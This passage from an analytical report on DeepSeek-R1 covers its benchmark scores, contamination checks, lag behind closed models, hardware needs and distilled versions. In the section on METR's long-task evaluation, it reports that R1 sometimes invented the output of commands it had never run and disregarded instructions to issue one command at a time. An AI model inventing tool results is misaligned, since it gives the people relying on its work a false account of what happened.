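People apparently could not have matched R1's results in mathematics earlier by asking an ordinary model the same question many times. When DeepSeek took 64 answers from GPT-4o to each AIME 2024 problem and used the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a separate set of 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and GPT-4o 24.7%. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in all. R1 therefore took much longer to answer, and it was better at algebra and number theory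 than at geometry and combinatorics.

### Contamination and newer problems

A test is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training text, because the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, it took mathematics problems only from competitions before 2023. It admits that a reworded question would pass the filter, and that tests published before 2024, including MATH, MMLU and GPQA, may be contaminated.

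R1's AIME 2024 score may also reflect answers seen in training. Students sat the exam early in 2024, and V3-Base's training text runs to July of that year, so the problems and solutions were online for months before the cut-off. This is a much less plausible explanation for R1's LiveCodeBench score, because those problems date from August 2024 onwards.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Because the exams may differ in difficulty, they used human contestants' results to predict each model's 2024 score from its 2025 score. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than predicted, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded its prediction by about 40%, which Balunovic and colleagues call extreme contamination. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less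 prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training sets.

The QwQ-32B-Preview result matters most for the capability floor. If the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 largely from memory, the public had a weaker mathematical model before R1 than the table suggests, so R1 raised the floor by a larger amount.

DeepSeek's own test on newer problems supports the same conclusion. Students sat the 2025 AIME in February, after R1's release, so R1 could not have trained on it. On one of its two 15-question papers, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers, o1 12.0 and V3 3.3. R1 fell from 79.8% on the 2024 exam to 75%, while V3 fell from 39.2% to 22%, widening the gap between them from about 41 points to 53. Fifteen questions is a small sample, and the 2025 paper may have suited some models better than others, but these results show no sign that R1's lead over earlier open models came from memorised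 answers.

The same check supports near-parity with o1. On the November 2024 AMC 12, a 150-point qualifying exam, R1 scored 143.7, o1 141.0 and V3 98.3. When the official formula combines these with AIME scores, R1 and o1 would both have qualified for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and V3 would have fallen far short.

Independent scores for R1 are somewhat lower than DeepSeek's. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) gives MathArena's results on four 2025 contests: 70.0% on the AIME, 41.7% on HMMT, 80.8% on the Brown University Math Olympiad and 67.0% on the Stanford Math Tournament, an average of 64.9%. The AIME figure covers both papers, with four attempts at each of the 30 problems. The uncertainty formula used by Balunovic and colleagues gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/120}\approx0.042$, so the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 78%, which includes DeepSeek's 75%.

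The HMMT score is a useful check on the high percentages in DeepSeek's table. The top 1% of human entrants scored 66.8% on the HMMT and 84.4% on the AIME, so R1 was well short of the best students on both. Even the 2025 contests were not entirely new, since a search found similar versions of eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem already online, though these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

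All these exams are graded only on the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by recognising a pattern or trying many cases. When human graders marked proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a later version of R1 got 2.9 points out of 42, even though the researchers had the model pick the best of 32 attempts at each problem. OpenAI's o3 got 7.0, and the best model in the comparison got 16.0. R1's scores on the AIME and MATH-500 are therefore good evidence of how well it solves problems with short answers, but very little evidence of how well it can do the work of a mathematician.

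### Longer tasks

The strongest evidence against parity comes from tasks that require a model to take many steps on a computer. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers 76 such tasks, in areas including cybersecurity, software engineering and AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used a copy of R1 on another company's servers.

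The tasks had taken human experts between five minutes and eight hours. A program passed R1's commands to the computer and returned the results. R1 had up to 10 hours and 8 million tokens for each run. METR then fitted a curve relating success to the time a human needed, and used it to estimate the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. This was 35 minutes for R1 and 33 minutes for V3.

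On this measure, the release barely moved the floor. METR rated R1 slightly above o1-preview and much below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR gives no figure for the full o1 on these tasks, but *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) had already placed V3 below o1, and R1's two extra minutes over V3 are unlikely to have closed the gap.

The comparison with o1 is more direct on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that require running experiments and using computing power efficiently to score well. On the six problems METR used, with 16 hours for each, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. It performed roughly as well as V3 and GPT-4o, and needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one.

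*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reaches a similar conclusion using WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that R1 did not catch up with the closed models on these problems. An updated R1 from May 2025 did better but was still behind o1.

R1 gained 895 rating points in programming contests but only two minutes on METR's tasks, which test different skills. A contest problem is short and fully specified, and the model submits one program. METR's longer tasks require the model to run something, read the result and change course, and METR found R1 bad at this. It sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run, issued several commands when told to issue one, or kept trying to fix code it should have abandoned. Such weaknesses are to be expected, because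 DeepSeek had trained R1 to reach right answers in a single response.

METR's result may understate what R1 could do. Its staff had spent less than a week adapting their program to R1, and this had already noticeably improved performance on practice tasks. They thought some basic further training for this kind of work could help significantly, though anyone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 got the model without it.

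The tests therefore support parity between R1 and o1 in competition mathematics with short answers and in contest programming, and results on newer exams make the mathematics finding fairly secure. SWE-bench Verified also supports parity, though it may be weak evidence. R1 scores somewhat lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond. Results on SimpleQA, Aider-Polyglot, RE-Bench and WeirdML do not support parity, and those on METR's longer tasks probably don't either.

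### How R1 had to be used

Even where R1 matched o1, the test conditions suited R1. DeepSeek found that R1 is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Adding a few worked examples, a common way to improve a model's answers, consistently made R1's worse, so DeepSeek removed them from the prompts of some standard tests. It also generated R1's answers with some randomness, because always taking the most probable token led to repetition and unstable scores. A user who reused prompts and settings from another model could get noticeably lower scores than the published ones.

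DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English and tested it in those two languages. When asked a question in another language, R1 might reason and even reply in English. METR also saw chains of thought that included languages other than the task's. For a user working in Portuguese or Hindi, DeepSeek's benchmarks are a poor guide to how close R1 came to o1.

R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was worse than existing models at producing structured output. A company needs these abilities if it wants a model to fill in forms or query a database. METR had to work around the lack of tool use by telling R1 to write each command in a marked block of text, which METR's program then found and ran. DeepSeek expected to add tool use in the next version because it did not think a suitable RL environment would be hard to build.

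## How long after o1 the release came

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, but only 34 days after OpenAI let developers use the finished o1 through its API. OpenAI's head start in reasoning models therefore looks modest if one counts from the preview, and almost nonexistent if one counts from the API release.

### Choosing a starting date

| What OpenAI did | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
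| Released o1-preview and published o1's scores | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| Released o1 in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| Released o1 in the API | 17 December 2024 | 34 |
| Announced o3 | 20 December 2024 | 31 |

For mathematics and contest programming, R1 came 46 days after o1. The count should start from the release of the model R1 matched, which in competition mathematics was the full o1, not the much weaker o1-preview. Counting from o1-preview adds 84 days when the full o1 was not yet public.

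The 34-day figure applies only to some developers. OpenAI was extending API access in stages, according to its *o1 and new tools for developers*. ITdaily's *OpenAI makes o1 model available in API for select developers* reported that developers needed to have spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI and made their first payment more than 30 days earlier. A developer who did not meet both conditions may have been able to download R1 before getting API access to o1.

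The 130-day figure is still a useful measure of how fast the idea spread. On 12 September OpenAI published o1's scores but released only the preview, because the finished model was not yet as easy to use as OpenAI's existing models. From that day competitors knew that large-scale RL on chains of thought worked. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website 69 days later.

The lag also depends on how close a match has to be. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the May 2026 edition, o1-preview scores 136.0, R1 139.9 and o1 142.8. R1 is clearly ahead of the preview and somewhat behind the full model, though the uncertainty ranges of R1 (137.4 to 145.2) and o1 (139.8 to 148.7) overlap a good deal. The lag is 46 days if a near-tie counts as a match. If an open model has to score higher than o1, R1 doesn't qualify, and DeepSeek's May 2025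 update narrowly missed at 142.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which scores 145.8, came out on 25 July 2025, 232 days after o1 reached ChatGPT.

None of these counts includes the time a closed model spends inside the company that built it. OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 appeared and, in the same *12 days* series of announcements, offered safety researchers early access to its next frontier models. It released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. So when DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI already had a stronger model that almost nobody outside the company could use. The open model Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exceeded o3's ECI score of 147.3 on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release and 403 days after its announcement.

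The 46 days between the releases are therefore a poor estimate of how far DeepSeek's research was behind OpenAI's. DeepSeek was probably further behind than that, though it also had unreleased models. Only public releases count toward the capability floor.

### Was R1 early?

R1 was not especially quick compared with other large open releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as each open model and the day the open model's weights became public. He used scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for R1. Among 2026 releases, it was 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

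Raschka's lag of 130 days starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so at least one of them must score as high as R1 on the Progress Index. Both score lower than R1 on Epoch AI's ECI, where o1 is the first closed model to reach R1's level. Raschka's method would therefore have given a lag of 46 days instead of 130 if he had used ECI scores.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. R1's lag looks ordinary by comparison, whether counted from o1's full release (46 days, or about 1.5 months) or from o1-preview (130 days, or about 4.3 months).

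Individual lags varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was already level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Meta released it in July 2024, six months before R1. It stayed level with the best closed model until o1-mini came out that September.

R1's release looks fast compared with the last time open developers had to reproduce a new kind of closed model. On the programming problems in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up on those problems.

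Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think this is the right way to make the comparison in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In their account, each era begins when a closed laboratory makes an advance and takes the lead, which it loses as others work out what it did. They argue that a single set of benchmarks cannot cover all three eras because developers optimise for each benchmark until every good model does well on it. They therefore chose separate benchmarks for each era and ran most of them themselves, using the software and hardware in use when each open model came out. They conclude that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch the era's first closed model.

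The estimate rests on only two halvings across three eras. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked the models and benchmarks by judgement, and drawing the era boundaries differently could give a different factor. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact factor. The trend explains how R1 could impress people who remembered the wait for an open GPT-4 while being fairly average in Raschka's list.

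### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates for security work are longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The best open model in its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

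AISI also ran full simulated attacks. One has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and a model may stall because it plans badly over long tasks rather than because it lacks security skills. From both kinds of test, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, the period when R1 came out.

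| Source | Measure | Open models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, on the day of release | Five large releases, 2024–2026 | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over levels of capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Separate benchmarks for each era | Three eras since 2022 | Halves with each era |
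| AISI | Security tasks | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Security tasks | Leading models of mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because of when the lag is measured. Raschka's headline figures are for release day, when an open model is at its most competitive. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May, so it includes the weeks between strong open models.

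A model's weights can also come out later than its hosted version. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, notes that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Measuring the lag to the hosted release instead of the weights would make it up to eleven days shorter.

The treatment of ties affects the measured lag even more. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index each time. In the 2026 analysis, it used a lenient threshold, counting an open model as having caught a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

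Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though it also says private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies that host open models run them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's 3.5 months gives seven, which is within AISI's range for 2025. The agreement could be a coincidence, because closed developers may be further ahead in security than in other subjects.

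Other subjects give other answers. In a list of its findings, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that open models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measure of task length and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla's estimate is that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that at any given date the best closed model can handle tasks about

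$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx1.74$$

times as long as the best open one can. A lag in months tells a user rather little without the speed of progress, because the same four months cover a much larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly.

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's second average was half a month longer than its first, but it calculated the two differently, so the rise is weak evidence that the gap is growing. AISI's range fell. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in security. AISI had cautioned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that April.

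AISI cares about the lag because it is the time defenders have to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, security teams can use those models to find and repair weaknesses first. Defenders had 46 days from the release of the full o1 model to prepare for its abilities becoming available without OpenAI's controls, or 130 days if they started at the September post.

### How long R1 remained the best open model

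R1 led the open models on Epoch AI's scores for 128 days, until DeepSeek replaced it with R1-0528 on 28 May 2025. DeepSeek had taken about as long to follow o1-preview.

The first serious challenger was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released on 5 March as the finished version of QwQ-32B-Preview. Epoch AI's October 2025 table lists it without a score, so the table doesn't show whether it passed R1. QwQ-32B has only 32 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, so it would have been important even if it fell slightly short. DeepSeek's March update of V3 scored 137.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, scored 133.1, both below R1.

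Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released on 29 April, effectively tied with R1. In the May 2026 edition of the index, it scores 139.7, a tenth of a point behind R1. In the October 2025 edition, it trailed by 2.5 points (135.5 against 138.0). Epoch AI re-estimates every score as it adds results, and since the gap changed by more than two points between editions, it is too small to settle which model was better.

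R1-0528, which scored 142.2, kept the lead for 58 days. Alibaba's July version of Qwen3, which also passed o1, then raised the floor by 3.6 points. By early August, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had also passed the original R1, with a score of 140.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December, and two Moonshot models scored higher in 2026: Kimi K2.5 with 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 with 151.6 in April.

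Closed models were also improving. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores 141.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 145.1 in March 2025. R1 was never the best model available to users on this index, but it was the best open one for about four months.

As of 3 December 2026, Raschka lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open model, with 337 points on the Progress Index, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo leads the American open models with 323. Kimi is about three months behind the closed models and Ergo about six, measured from when a closed model first reached the same score.

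Those lags measure how long open models took to match an earlier closed model, not how far they trailed the best closed model of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with figures from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. It was not yet known how long open models would take to make up those nine points.

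### The floor without R1

If DeepSeek had never published R1, the weights of other models would still have gone on accumulating. Let $F(t)$ be the capability floor at date $t$, as before, and let $F_{-}(t)$ be the floor with R1 and R1-0528 taken out. R1's contribution at that date is

$$\Delta(t)=F(t)-F_{-}(t).$$

Open releases are permanent in the sense that $F(t)$ cannot fall, but $\Delta(t)$ can, and it reaches zero once somebody else publishes a better model. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 give the following values.

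| Date | New open model | Floor | Floor without R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | 139.9 | 133.1 | 6.7 |
| 24 March | V3 update | 139.9 | 137.2 | 2.7 |
| 29 April | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 139.9 | 139.7 | 0.1 |
| 28 May | R1-0528 | 142.2 | 139.7 | 2.5 |
| 12 July | Kimi K2 | 142.2 | 140.6 | 1.6 |
| 25 July | Qwen3 Thinking | 145.8 | 145.8 | 0.0 |

(The differences use unrounded scores. Before R1 the floor is V3, because QwQ-32B-Preview has no score.)

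At the end of June 2025 the difference was 2.5 points, or 3.5 on the October 2025 scores. The closed frontier rose about 1.2 points a month, from 136.0 with o1-preview in September 2024 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, without R1 the public would have been two to three months behind where it actually was, and the difference would have disappeared a month later.

This overstates how well a world without R1 would have done, because it assumes that every other developer would still have published the same model on the same day. DeepSeek's rivals had R1's weights, outputs and training recipe from January onwards. Alibaba released Qwen3 three months later, which was enough time to learn from all three, and DeepSeek could apply its own methods to V3.

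At the other extreme, an estimate that excludes every later model that might have owed something to R1 is surely too pessimistic. It puts the mid-2025 floor at V3's 133.1, nine points below the actual figure, a difference of seven or eight months of progress. OpenAI had told everyone what to try in its September post, and several companies had tried building reasoning models before R1 came out. Alibaba published QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, and Epoch AI dates Google's first Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to December.

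The usual lag gives another estimate of when an open model would have matched o1 without R1. Adding Epoch AI's average of 3.5 months to o1's release in ChatGPT gives a date around 20 March 2025, and adding the upper end of the interval, 5.3 months, gives the middle of May. The average includes R1 and counts near-ties, so it slightly understates the lag. By this estimate, R1 brought an open match for o1 forward by two to four months. A fair guess for the floor at the end of June 2025 is between o1-preview's 136 and Qwen3's 140, which would have left the public two to five months behind.

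All of this assumes that someone else would have published the weights. A company with such a model might have kept it on its own servers, as OpenAI and Google did. Alibaba is the best reason to think someone would have published, since it had released the weights of its main Qwen2.5 models and QwQ-32B-Preview before R1 existed, and it overtook DeepSeek in July. R1 may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b, but leaving that model out doesn't change the table, because Qwen3 Thinking was already ahead of it.

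## Who could run R1, and the six distilled models

Anyone with about 700 gigabytes of free disk space could download R1. Running it is harder because the weights have to fit in fast memory, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If only a few companies could run R1, its release raised the capability floor for them but hardly for anyone else. The six distilled models that DeepSeek released the same day need far less memory.

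### How much memory R1 needs

A model with $N$ parameters at $b$ bits each takes up $Nb/8$ bytes. DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB. The download is slightly larger, at 685 billion parameters according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, because it includes an extra 14-billion-parameter module that can speed up text generation.

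A standard server for this work has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, which is too little to hold R1's weights alone. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed. R1 computes with only 37 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 671 billion have to be in memory.

R1 also needs memory for the text it is working on, and it writes a lot of text. Figures in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) imply that it needs roughly 190 GB on top of the weights when the text can run to 32,000 tokens, for a total of about 860 GB. DeepSeek's instructions use two servers with a total of 16 H800s, which are NVIDIA GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. At $2 per GPU per hour, the rental price assumed in the cost estimates in *DeepSeek-R1*, those servers cost $32 an hour,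 or about $770 a day. A small company can afford that for a project, but few individuals would pay it to ask a model questions.

### Compressed versions

One way around the problem is quantisation, which rounds each parameter so that it takes up fewer bits. Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese telecoms company China Unicom tested several compressed versions of R1.

| Version of R1 | File size | Memory in use | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
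|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (DeepSeek's API) | about 670 GB | – | 77.5% | 69.6% | 64.2% |
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 568 GB | 75.4% | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| 3-bit, standard | 298 GB | 487 GB | 72.5% | 65.8% | 62.0% |
| 3-bit, dynamic | 281 GB | 469 GB | 75.4% | 69.0% | 63.2% |
| 2-bit, dynamic | 212 GB | 398 GB | 75.8% | 68.9% | 61.4% |

The 4-bit version fits on a single eight-GPU server, using 71 GB of each GPU's 80. The "dynamic" versions keep more bits for the parts of the model that rounding damages most. Zhao and colleagues designed the dynamic 3-bit version, which also fits on a server with eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips, each with only 64 GB.

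Zhao and colleagues put the average loss from 4-bit compression at 0.68%. This slightly understates the loss, because more than half of the weight in their average goes to three broad multiple-choice tests that compression barely affects, while the AIME gets less than 4%. The AIME score fell by about two points, but that may be chance, since scores varied by three points or more between runs. Careless compression does much more damage. When they used an ordinary 2-bit method on V3, its AIME score fell from 38.3% to 15.4%.

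So one server could replace two with little loss of quality, but R1 was still too large for a normal desktop computer. A high-end gaming card had 24 GB of memory at the time, and the 2-bit version would need 17 such cards. The free program llama.cpp can run a model from a computer's ordinary memory instead, which is cheaper but far slower.

### Paying someone else to run it

Most people had no reason to run R1 themselves, because DeepSeek sold access through its API for $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek's price fell to $0.14 per million for input that its servers had recently processed and stored. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per competition mathematics problem, so a solution cost just under 2 cents. An o1 answer of the same length would have cost 53 cents.

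A company running its own copy of R1 could not easily match DeepSeek's price. If it rented 16 GPUs for $32 an hour in total, it would have to produce 14.6 million output tokens an hour, or about 4,000 a second, to bring its cost down to $2.19 per million. A server can do that only by answering many users at once. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for running R1 locally: DeepSeek's service was often overloaded, and organisations in healthcare, finance and government have to keep their data under their own control.

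DeepSeek's API, like OpenAI's, did not raise the capability floor, but R1's licence let anyone with suitable servers sell access to the model. NVIDIA put the May update, R1-0528, on its trial service on 9 June, twelve days after DeepSeek published the weights (NVIDIA, 2025). Hosts could also run R1 on other companies' chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes an 8-bit version on Huawei's Ascend 910 that scored about as well as DeepSeek's API, though the comparison leaves out benchmarks where the test settings differed.

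These hosts made R1 public for people without a server. A host can refuse or monitor a customer, but the customer can go to another host, and no single company can take R1 off the market. People who want to keep their requests private still need their own hardware, and the distilled models matter more to them.

### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

In the classic form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible next token. That requires access to the teacher's internal calculations. DeepSeek used a simpler form that needs only the teacher's written answers. For a question $x$ with a worked answer $y$, it adjusted the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

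$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of the worked answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas in R1-Zero's training the model wrote thousands of tokens and then got one reward for the whole answer.

DeepSeek trained the six distilled models on the same 804,745 examples it used for R1, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics, the 14- and 32-billion ones from the general Qwen2.5, and the 8- and 70-billion ones from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained each model on the full set of examples two or three times and did no RL. It thought RL could improve the models substantially, but left that to others.

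This took very little computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With an average of 5,355 tokens per example, one pass for the 32-billion-parameter student comes to

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(804{,}745\times5{,}355)\approx8\times10^{20}$$

operations. If a GPU sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a reasonable assumption for an H800, one pass takes under 600 GPU-hours, and three passes cost less than $3,500 at $2 an hour. By the same rule, pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 4,000 times as many operations as one pass.

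The estimate leaves out the cost of training the teacher model and of generating the examples with it, but an outsider wouldn't have to pay for the teacher's training. The 4.3 billion output tokens needed for a training set of this length would have cost about $9,400 through DeepSeek's API, plus the cost of any wrong answers the buyer discarded.

### What the small models could do

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
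|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Llama 8B | 4 GB | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
| Qwen 14B | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen 32B | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Llama 70B | 35 GB | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| o1-mini | – | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 53.8% | 1,820 |
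| R1 | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

(B stands for billion parameters. The memory column is simple arithmetic, and real 4-bit files are somewhat larger.)

DeepSeek's announcement said the 32B and 70B models were on par with o1-mini. They scored higher than o1-mini on four of the five tests. The exception was Codeforces, where the 32B model would finish ahead of o1-mini about one time in three, according to the Elo formula. The 70B model is more than twice the size of the 32B model but no better at competition mathematics, so the choice of base model seems to matter a good deal.

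*DeepSeek-R1* calls it remarkable that the 1.5B model outperforms the best closed models. The comparison includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not o1. The 1.5B model beat GPT-4o and Claude in mathematics and on Codeforces, but it was well behind both on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get 25%.

The paper also says that the distilled models beat the instruction-following versions of the models they came from, but it gives no scores for those versions. For a rough comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which is one generation older than the model used to make the 7B distilled model, scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model scored 55.5%. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared several models before and after distillation on 27 kinds of task. The largest gain was in complex mathematics,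 where it averaged 62.86%.

For someone with one gaming card, the best earlier option was probably QwQ-32B-Preview, which takes up the same memory as the 32B distilled model. DeepSeek measured the distilled model at 22.6 points higher on AIME 2024, 7.6 on GPQA Diamond and 15.3 on LiveCodeBench. The AIME figure is unreliable because of QwQ-32B-Preview's contamination, which may also affect the distilled model, since its base comes from the same Alibaba family. The LiveCodeBench result is more trustworthy. R1 itself scored 24 points higher than QwQ-32B-Preview on that test, so a person with one card got nearly two-thirds of the improvement that a company with a server did.

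This depends on the 32B model still working well at 4 bits, and it seems to. Zhao and colleagues measured 70.4% on AIME 2024 at 4 bits and 69.6% uncompressed, a difference well within the noise. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also found 4-bit weights nearly lossless for the distilled Qwen models, with a drop of 1.36% for the smallest. It calls 3 bits risky, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw the 32B model drop only 0.68% at 3 bits. Both may be right, because the "3-bit" format Zhao and colleagues used keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

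Even when compressed to 2 bits, R1 beats the 4-bit 32B model by about five points on AIME 2024 and seven on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU. But the 32B model's file is less than a tenth of the size.

Small reasoning models are also slow because their answers are long, which memory figures do not reflect. Before V3 or R1 came out, DeepSeek tried distilling R1 into one of its older models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that this raised scores in mathematics and programming but made the answers much longer. At 20 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a home computer, an answer of R1's average length in competition mathematics takes more than seven minutes.

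### Distillation against RL

A developer with a 32-billion-parameter model could also have applied R1-Zero's method directly, without a teacher. DeepSeek did this in the RL experiment described earlier, training Qwen2.5-32B, also the base model for the 32B student, on mathematics, programming and science questions.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
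|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

RL brought the model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, while distillation improved it much more and took much less computation. The RL model generated and trained on more than five million answers, over 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, while the distilled model trained on 800,000 existing answers two or three times.

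DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limit may still take stronger base models and more RL. This seems right, because the distilled models depend on a teacher that someone has to train first. Publication also matters more as a result, because once one laboratory has paid for RL on a very large model and published the results, others can get much of the benefit for a few thousand dollars.

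The experiment is limited as a general comparison because it was one RL run with one set of questions, and another team might have done better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that other groups were working to overcome the weakness of RL on small models. Several of them combined the two methods by applying RL to the distilled models. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, reached 79.7% on AIME 2024, practically the same as R1, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one went from 28.9% to 43.1%. DeepSeek was therefore right that RL could improve the distilled models further.

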